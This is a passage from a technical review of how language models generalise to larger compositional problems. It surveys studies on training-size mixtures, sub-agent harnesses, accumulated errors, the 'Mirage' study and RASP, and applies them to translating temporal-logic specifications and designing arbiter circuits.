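| Choosing premises, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Contradiction, T5 | 76% | 71% | 99% | 67% |
| Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 86% | 98% | 85% |

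Withholding the longest chains from training lowered scores by at most five points, while withholding the shortest lowered them by 13 to 32 points. Long chains were hard even for models that had trained on them, so without those models' scores as a ceiling, a score of 80% on the longest chains would have looked like a failure to generalise. The scores come from the best of two or three runs, so they are all probably a little too high.

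This is the opposite of the pattern that Yang and colleagues describe. A possible reason is that a two-step instruction names both steps, while in the proof task the model has to work out the number of premises for itself. After training without short chains, GPT-4o-mini often added premises that the proof didn't need, apparently because it had learned to expect long answers. If Vargas Guzmán and colleagues had accepted answers with extra premises, its accuracy on the withheld short chains would have risen by 9 points, and by 26 at the shortest length.

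Translating a specification is more like following Yang's instructions, because the English lists the requirements. Premises resemble constraints in that leaving one out makes the answer wrong, but the premises form a chain, and the model copies them from a list instead of writing them.

#### Mixing sizes

If a model can overfit to the sizes of its training examples, it makes sense to train it on a range of sizes. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, fine-tuned models on instructions that combined skills such as calculation and debugging. To 4,000 one-skill examples they added 500 that all combined the same number of skills, from two to six. On WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users, training on one-skill examples alone gave a score of −22.75. Adding two-skill examples raised it to 23.91,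 and adding six-skill examples instead raised it to 27.19. A mixture of all sizes from one to six scored highest, at 31.52.

If the mixture had 500 examples of every size, it also had five times as many combined examples as the single-size sets, which could explain its lead. The researchers did not look for the best proportions. WildBench does not sort its requests by number of skills, so these scores measure general ability and do not show how the model would do with seven skills. The skills are also only loosely similar to constraints, because a request can need calculation and debugging without stating either as a requirement.

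Ma and Anand's results on programs also support keeping small examples in the training set. A model trained only on depth-3 programs solved 0.2% of tasks, compared with 3.2% when the training set also included depths 1 and 2. A tester who sets a cap of 5 should therefore include every size from 1 to 5 and not fill the training set with specifications of size 5.

### Dividing a task among sub-agents

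In the experiments so far, one model handled the whole problem. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, the source of the earlier example about counting labels in a file, also tested systems that divide the problem. A harness is the program around a model that controls what text goes into each call. In one kind, the Recursive Language Model, the long input stays outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and passes them to sub-agents, which are further calls to a language model.

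The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. During training, the model with a harness improved about as much on the long versions as on the short ones. Without the harness, the same model often learned the short versions faster but improved less on the long ones. The researchers' explanation is that each call in the harness still receives a piece of familiar size, however long the whole input is. In one task, which required labelling many short entries, the sub-agents were about equally accurate on the short and long versions. Training had changed only how the main model divided the work, because the researchers did not train on the sub-agents' answers.

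Access to sub-agents was not enough for good results on longer inputs. A different harness, Pi, also had them, but it learned habits that failed as inputs grew longer, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

Most of the six tests increase the length of the text but not necessarily the number of things to get right. The clearest exception increases both, from two hidden items in up to 64,000 tokens to eight in 2 to 4 million tokens. Labelling separate entries is similar to translating separate constraints, but not to producing a circuit for the three-client arbiter, because the arbiter's constraints interact.

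### Training sizes, test sizes and outcomes

| Study | What counts as a part | Training sizes | Test sizes | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Language skill shown in a text | 1–3 | 1–5 | Supervised fine-tuning | Full marks at four skills rose from 0% to 8% (LLaMA, training skills) |
| Yang and colleagues | Step in an instruction | One size at a time, 1–4 | 1–4 | Supervised fine-tuning | Three-step training came within 0.2 ROUGE-L points of the four-step ceiling (7-billion-parameter model) |
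| Park and colleagues | Number in a puzzle | 3–4 | 3–6 | Reinforcement learning | 68% at five numbers and 41% at six within 32 attempts; 36% and 10% per attempt |
| Ma and Anand, supervised | Level of program depth | 1–2 or 1–3 | 2–4 | Supervised fine-tuning | Weak transfer to greater depth, about 2% |
| Ma and Anand, reinforcement | Level of program depth | 1–5, after supervised training on smaller depths | 2–4 | Reinforcement learning | No detectable gain at depths 3 and 4 |
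| Pyatkin and colleagues | Constraint on a written answer | Up to 1–6 | At most 2 or 3 | Reinforcement learning | Training with up to five or six beat stopping at three |
| Vargas Guzmán and colleagues | Premise in a chain | All but the five longest or five shortest lengths | The withheld lengths | Supervised fine-tuning | Within 5 points of the ceiling on longer chains; 13 to 32 points below it on shorter ones |
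| Wei and colleagues | Skill needed for a request | 1–6, separately and mixed | Not sorted by size | Supervised fine-tuning | The mixture of sizes scored highest |
| *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* | Piece of a long input | Short versions | 2–64 times longer | Reinforcement learning with sub-agents | Gains on long versions kept pace with those on short ones |

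## What success and failure show about compositional reasoning

A model's score on larger problems does not by itself show whether the model has learned a general rule for combining parts or only matches patterns, because the same score could be explained in several other ways. Researchers have still drawn both conclusions, with some taking success as evidence of a general rule and others taking failure as evidence of pattern matching.

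### The argument from success

Suppose a translator trained on specifications with up to five constraints does well on specifications with ten. The argument that it composes goes like this:

1. The model saw no specification with more than five constraints.
2. It translates specifications with ten constraints correctly.
3. It could do this only by learning a rule for combining constraints.
4. Therefore, it has learned such a rule.

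Testers can rarely confirm that a model saw no larger specifications in pre-training, because they can't check the data. The Transformers that Hahn and colleagues trained to write traces are an exception, because they had no pre-training. If a model's pre-training did include larger specifications, the test would not be evidence of extrapolation, but the model may still have learned a rule from those specifications.

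When software outside the model does the combining, as with the scripts and sub-agents described earlier, a high score is evidence about the whole system.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had models write out long multiplication step by step and compared the steps with the correct working. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size missing from the training data, 82.3% of their correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The models had apparently found these answers some other way, and Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised common products in pre-training.

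Even without any of these problems, the rule may simply be to translate each requirement separately and join the results with ∧. The model still has to keep its place, leave nothing out and stop at the right point, so this is productivity in the sense used by Hupkes and colleagues. But it doesn't have to reason about how one constraint affects another, so a high translation score doesn't show that it could design an arbiter.

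### When a new constraint changes the whole answer

A fourth client adds one response constraint, □(r₄ → ◇g₄), and three exclusion constraints to the three-client arbiter. A translator can write these four formulas without looking at the existing six, but a circuit designer has to change how the grant rotates among the clients, as when going from two clients to three.

Deadlines make the constraints interact more strongly. Suppose each client must get its grant within three steps, counting the step of the request. The rotating circuit meets this deadline for three clients. No circuit can meet it for four, because all four may request the bus at once and only three grants fit into three steps. The new constraints are no harder to translate, but the correct answer to the production task is now that no circuit exists.

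Changing one constraint can also force a redesign when the number of constraints stays the same. For example, a specification might require responses for clients 1, 2 and 3, and exclusions between clients 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. A circuit can satisfy these six constraints by alternating between two turns, one granting clients 1 and 3 together and the other granting client 2. Replacing the last exclusion with one between clients 1 and 3 changes only one formula in the translation. But the two-turn circuit no longer works, because the new specification is the three-client arbiter, which needs three turns.

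Success at producing circuits for such specifications is therefore better evidence that a model reasons about the whole specification than success at translating them. It isn't conclusive, because the model may have recalled the rotating design.

### The argument from failure

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. The model handles specifications with up to five constraints.
2. Its accuracy falls on larger ones.
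3. A model that had learned to combine constraints would stay accurate.
4. Therefore, it has not learned to combine them.

A model could compose constraints and still become less accurate as specifications grow. The independence baseline, which is the accuracy expected if the model satisfies each constraint independently, falls as constraints are added, even if the model handles each one as well as before. In production, conventional tools also fail on many large specifications, although they follow exact rules for combining constraints.

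Dziri and colleagues made an influential version of this argument. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems in which neither number had more than four digits, and on smaller sets for two other tasks. One was a logic puzzle whose clues are interacting constraints on who lives in which house. GPT-3 was nearly perfect at the trained sizes and failed on larger problems, even when the training examples showed every step. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. In support, they found that the calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in training than those behind wrong ones.

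#### Accumulated errors

Dziri and colleagues also proved that errors accumulate. Suppose a task needs n separate results, each wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent. The probability of a wrong final answer is then greater than

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

where c limits how often wrong intermediate results happen to give the right final answer. If c is close to zero, the probability of success is at most about (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the independence baseline with p = 1 − ε. The proof assumes that the model combines the n results perfectly. A decline of this shape is therefore no evidence that a model can't compose.

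Their classification of mistakes has a similar weakness. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, which the researchers took as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. But one early local error turns every later step that depends on it into a propagation error, even in a model that combines steps correctly.

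*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the numbers. Qwen3-32B did best among the models that answered without written reasoning. It was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

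The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. A model can therefore score below the independence baseline because its own earlier errors mislead it, rather than because it has difficulty combining parts.

Reasoning models do much better. When Sinha and colleagues gave many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 steps without a mistake about half the time, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 at the same success rate. If the error rate is constant, 2,100 steps corresponds to about one mistake in 3,000 steps. They also found that earlier mistakes didn't affect the reasoning models.

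Models also improved at multiplication, although *Faith and Fate* had described step-by-step solutions as unable to overcome the basic problem. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model's original training data included written steps for only a quarter of the five-digit problems. After a switch to reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose quickly and its answers became longer. This result and the running totals show that accumulated errors are a much less severe limit than they seemed in 2023, but they don't show that models can go beyond the sizes in their training data.

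#### Too little computation

A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing each token. A model that has to answer immediately may fail on a large problem even if it can do each step. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10, and addition. By writing out the steps, it can calculate 4 × 23 as 10 × (4 × 2) + 4 × 3, although it has never multiplied by a two-digit number such as 23. Without writing them out, it may have to learn two-digit multiplication as a separate skill.

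In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply three operations in a row, such as reversal or removing duplicates, to a string of symbols. They then tested it on longer sequences of operations.

| Operations in the test | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
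| Trained without written steps | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

When the model wrote out its steps, most of what it learned carried over to chains three times as long. Its scores without written steps, seen alone, could suggest that it cannot compose. But even with written steps, accuracy fell more than it would have if errors were independent and equally likely at each operation. In that case, 99.3% accuracy at three operations would imply 98% at nine. Instead, the error rate per operation rose from about 0.2% to 2.5%.

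The paper also proves that the error on a whole chain is at most proportional to the sum of the errors on its steps, provided the steps in long chains resemble those in training. In the experiment, each written step listed the operations still to be done, so the first step of a nine-operation chain had a longer list than any in training. That may be why the error rate rose.

#### Output limits and unfamiliar formats

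Some failures have practical causes. For example, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on some synthesis problems, so those failures don't show whether it could combine the constraints. Accuracy also depends on what the written steps include. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, accuracy on seven-operation chains fell from 85% to 68% when the steps left out the current string and the remaining operations.

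### The "Mirage" study and later evidence

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. (This is a different team from the one that studied combinations of language skills.) Their models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end.

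A model trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter test right and every test with two, three, five or six letters wrong. Given five letters, it answered with four. Accuracy also fell to zero on strings that contained new letters or put familiar letters in a new order. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on chains of two operations, scored 100% on chains of two and at most 0.3% on chains of one or three.

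The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and even the two pre-trained ones were small by current standards. But the results were similar at every model size, so scale is probably a less serious limit than the training data. When every training string has four letters, the rule "always write four letters" fits all the examples. The models failed on shorter strings as well as longer ones, which suggests they had learned a fixed length. When the researchers arranged the training text so that its effective length varied, results at other lengths improved. A held-out-size test that trains on every size from 1 to 5 gives the model much better evidence that size can vary.

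Other results in the study are harder to attribute to a single training length. A model trained on the alphabet operation followed by the move still did the move when asked to do the alphabet operation twice. In another test, models trained on the operations in one order had to use the reverse order. Every written step was wrong, but every answer was right because the order doesn't affect the result. The models were also sensitive to changes in format. Corrupting 5% of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B, with no change in size.

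The "Mirage" study also includes a theorem that gives an upper bound on test loss. The bound is the training loss, plus 2B times a measure of how much the training and test data differ, plus a term for sampling error, where B is the largest possible loss. In a held-out-size test, the training and test sizes don't overlap, so the measure of difference reaches its maximum of 1. The bound is then at least twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem predicts neither success nor failure.

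Experiments with more varied training have given better results. Liang and colleagues left one of their five operations out of all multi-step training examples but kept it in the single-step ones. On chains of nine operations, accuracy was between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation they left out. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which cites the "Mirage" study, reports that Transformers generalise compositionally within a task when their training includes written steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to follow chains solved every test example, including ones more complex than any in training.

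These experiments also used artificial tasks, so they don't show how far written reasoning generalises in everyday use. But they show that the failures in the "Mirage" study are not inevitable, and that the variety of the training data has a large effect.

### The RASP conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks extend to longer inputs. They used a version of RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a Transformer can carry out. They conjectured that a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

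- A single Transformer could do the task correctly at every length.
- A short RASP program can express the solution.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. The program finds the last number written, adds one, and stops at the target. Models trained on sequences of 60 or more numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. The "Mirage" experiment with four-letter strings does not meet the condition on variety.

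Translating a list of requirements resembles counting, in that the model finds the next requirement, writes its formula, and stops when none remain. The conjecture therefore gives some reason to expect translation to extend to more constraints, provided that a short program can also translate each requirement. This reasoning does not carry over to circuit synthesis, which a short program without loops is unlikely to solve in general.

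Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on small algorithmic tasks with models trained from scratch, but did not prove it. They present it as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that a trained model contains the RASP program. A model may still generalise on a task that has no such program. For instance, RASP programs can't contain loops, but *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a network that repeats its layers more times on longer problems, and reports better results on those problems.

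Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) extended this theory to written reasoning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. For an idealised learner with a fixed set of symbols, written steps generalise reliably to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. If the learner can also use an unlimited supply of markers to label positions, it can learn to extend any computation to longer inputs.

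Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 also generally did better on long logical formulas when the prompt marked the parts with numbers. Numbering the requirements in a specification might similarly help a translator keep track of which one it is translating.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) uses this theory against the argument from success. It argues that a model can match the true rule on every size in a benchmark and still differ from it on larger ones, so no finite benchmark can prove that the model has learned the rule. This is a fair objection to claims about all sizes, but a developer who needs to handle 30 constraints can test the model on specifications with 30. The result by Kraus and colleagues also predicts failure only for problems outside TC⁰, and it doesn't give the size at which failure begins.

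### A theorem about combining models

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, proved when several models can work together on one text. They start with a base model p_b and specialists p₁ to pₖ. For each new token, the combined model multiplies their probabilities as follows and rescales the result to add up to 1:

p_b × (p₁/p_b) × (p₂/p_b) × … × (pₖ/p_b)

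Suppose the base model copies text, one specialist copies it but changes A to B, and another copies it but changes C to D. At an A, the second specialist gives the same probabilities as the base model, so the ratio between them is 1. The base model's probability then cancels, which leaves the first specialist's prediction. The theorem guarantees the right combined behaviour if each specialist differs from the base model only on its own part of the text and these parts don't overlap.

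Independent constraints could meet this condition. For example, one specialist might translate response constraints and another might translate exclusion constraints, each writing its own formulas. An arbiter circuit is unlikely to meet it, because every decision about a grant depends on several constraints at once.

The guarantee also covers longer texts, but only if the condition still holds and each specialist still works at the new length. Kumar and colleagues say they have not proved that ordinary Transformers generalise to longer inputs. The theorem concerns separate models combined by a formula, so it doesn't show that a single model learns to combine constraints in this way. In practice, combining a mathematics model with a coding model worked fairly well, but adding more specialists sharply reduced text quality because the combined model no longer reliably stopped at the right point.

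### Tests that separate the explanations

Each rival explanation predicts a different result when the tester changes one thing.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Large specifications in pre-training | Replace the LTL operators with new symbols, defined in the prompt | Accuracy at large sizes falls further than the new small-size scores predict |
| Piecewise work | Ask for circuits for independent and interacting constraints at equal size | The model succeeds only on the independent ones |
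| Surface shortcut | Swap one constraint | The model gives the old answer |
| Outside software | Remove scripts and sub-agents | Accuracy drops at large sizes |
| Accumulated errors | Supply nine correct translations and ask for the tenth | Accuracy on the tenth matches accuracy at small sizes |
| Output limit | Raise the limit | Accuracy recovers |
| Unfamiliar format | Use the training layout and number the requirements | Accuracy recovers |
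| Too little computation | Allow written steps | Accuracy recovers |

To test whether interacting constraints are harder than independent ones, the tester can compare a pair of separate two-client arbiters with one three-client arbiter of the same size. Suppose a model trained on sizes up to 3 produces correct circuits for 60% of specifications like the pair and 20% of those like the three-client arbiter. If the ceiling model scores 65% and 25%, interacting constraints are hard for both models, and the size cap explains little of the difficulty. If the ceiling model scores 65% and 60%, the capped model has specifically failed to learn from small examples how to handle interacting constraints.

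The number of turns is a possible confound. Any selection of up to five responses and exclusions from the arbiter family has a two-turn solution, so a model trained on these with K = 5 has seen no example that requires a third turn. Comparing the three-client arbiter with the two-turn specification of size 6 described earlier shows whether the extra turn causes any failure.

Deleting a constraint from an arbiter's specification is a good test of translation, because exactly one formula should disappear, but a poor test of circuit production, because the old circuit still satisfies the remaining constraints. A better test of production is to replace client 3's response constraint with □¬g₃, which forbids any grant to client 3. A model that reproduces the rotating design will fail because it still gives client 3 a turn, while one that uses the specification can alternate between clients 1 and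 2.

Unfamiliar notation can make even small specifications harder, so a tester who introduces it needs a new baseline. If the new symbols reduce per-constraint accuracy at small sizes from 95% to 90%, the expected joint accuracy for ten constraints falls from 60% to 35%. Only a score well below 35% would suggest that the model had relied on familiarity with large specifications.

A model can get each part of a specification right but combine the parts wrongly. LTLGuard, for example, joined three correct formulas with "or". Mistakes in the individual formulas can't explain that answer, so it is direct evidence of a failure to combine. For circuits, the tester can ask for a solution to every set of five of the three-client arbiter's six constraints, and then to all six together. A model that fails only on the full set can still handle each constraint and most combinations of them.

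A researcher with access to a model's weights can replace its internal activity for one requirement with its activity for another. If only the formula for that requirement changes, the model is probably translating each requirement separately. In a model that produces circuits, changing one exclusion should affect the timing of several grants. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of the expected algorithm inside their counting models.

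Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace testing, because the final answer may not depend on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often the final answer depended on each step. The figure was 74% to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4.
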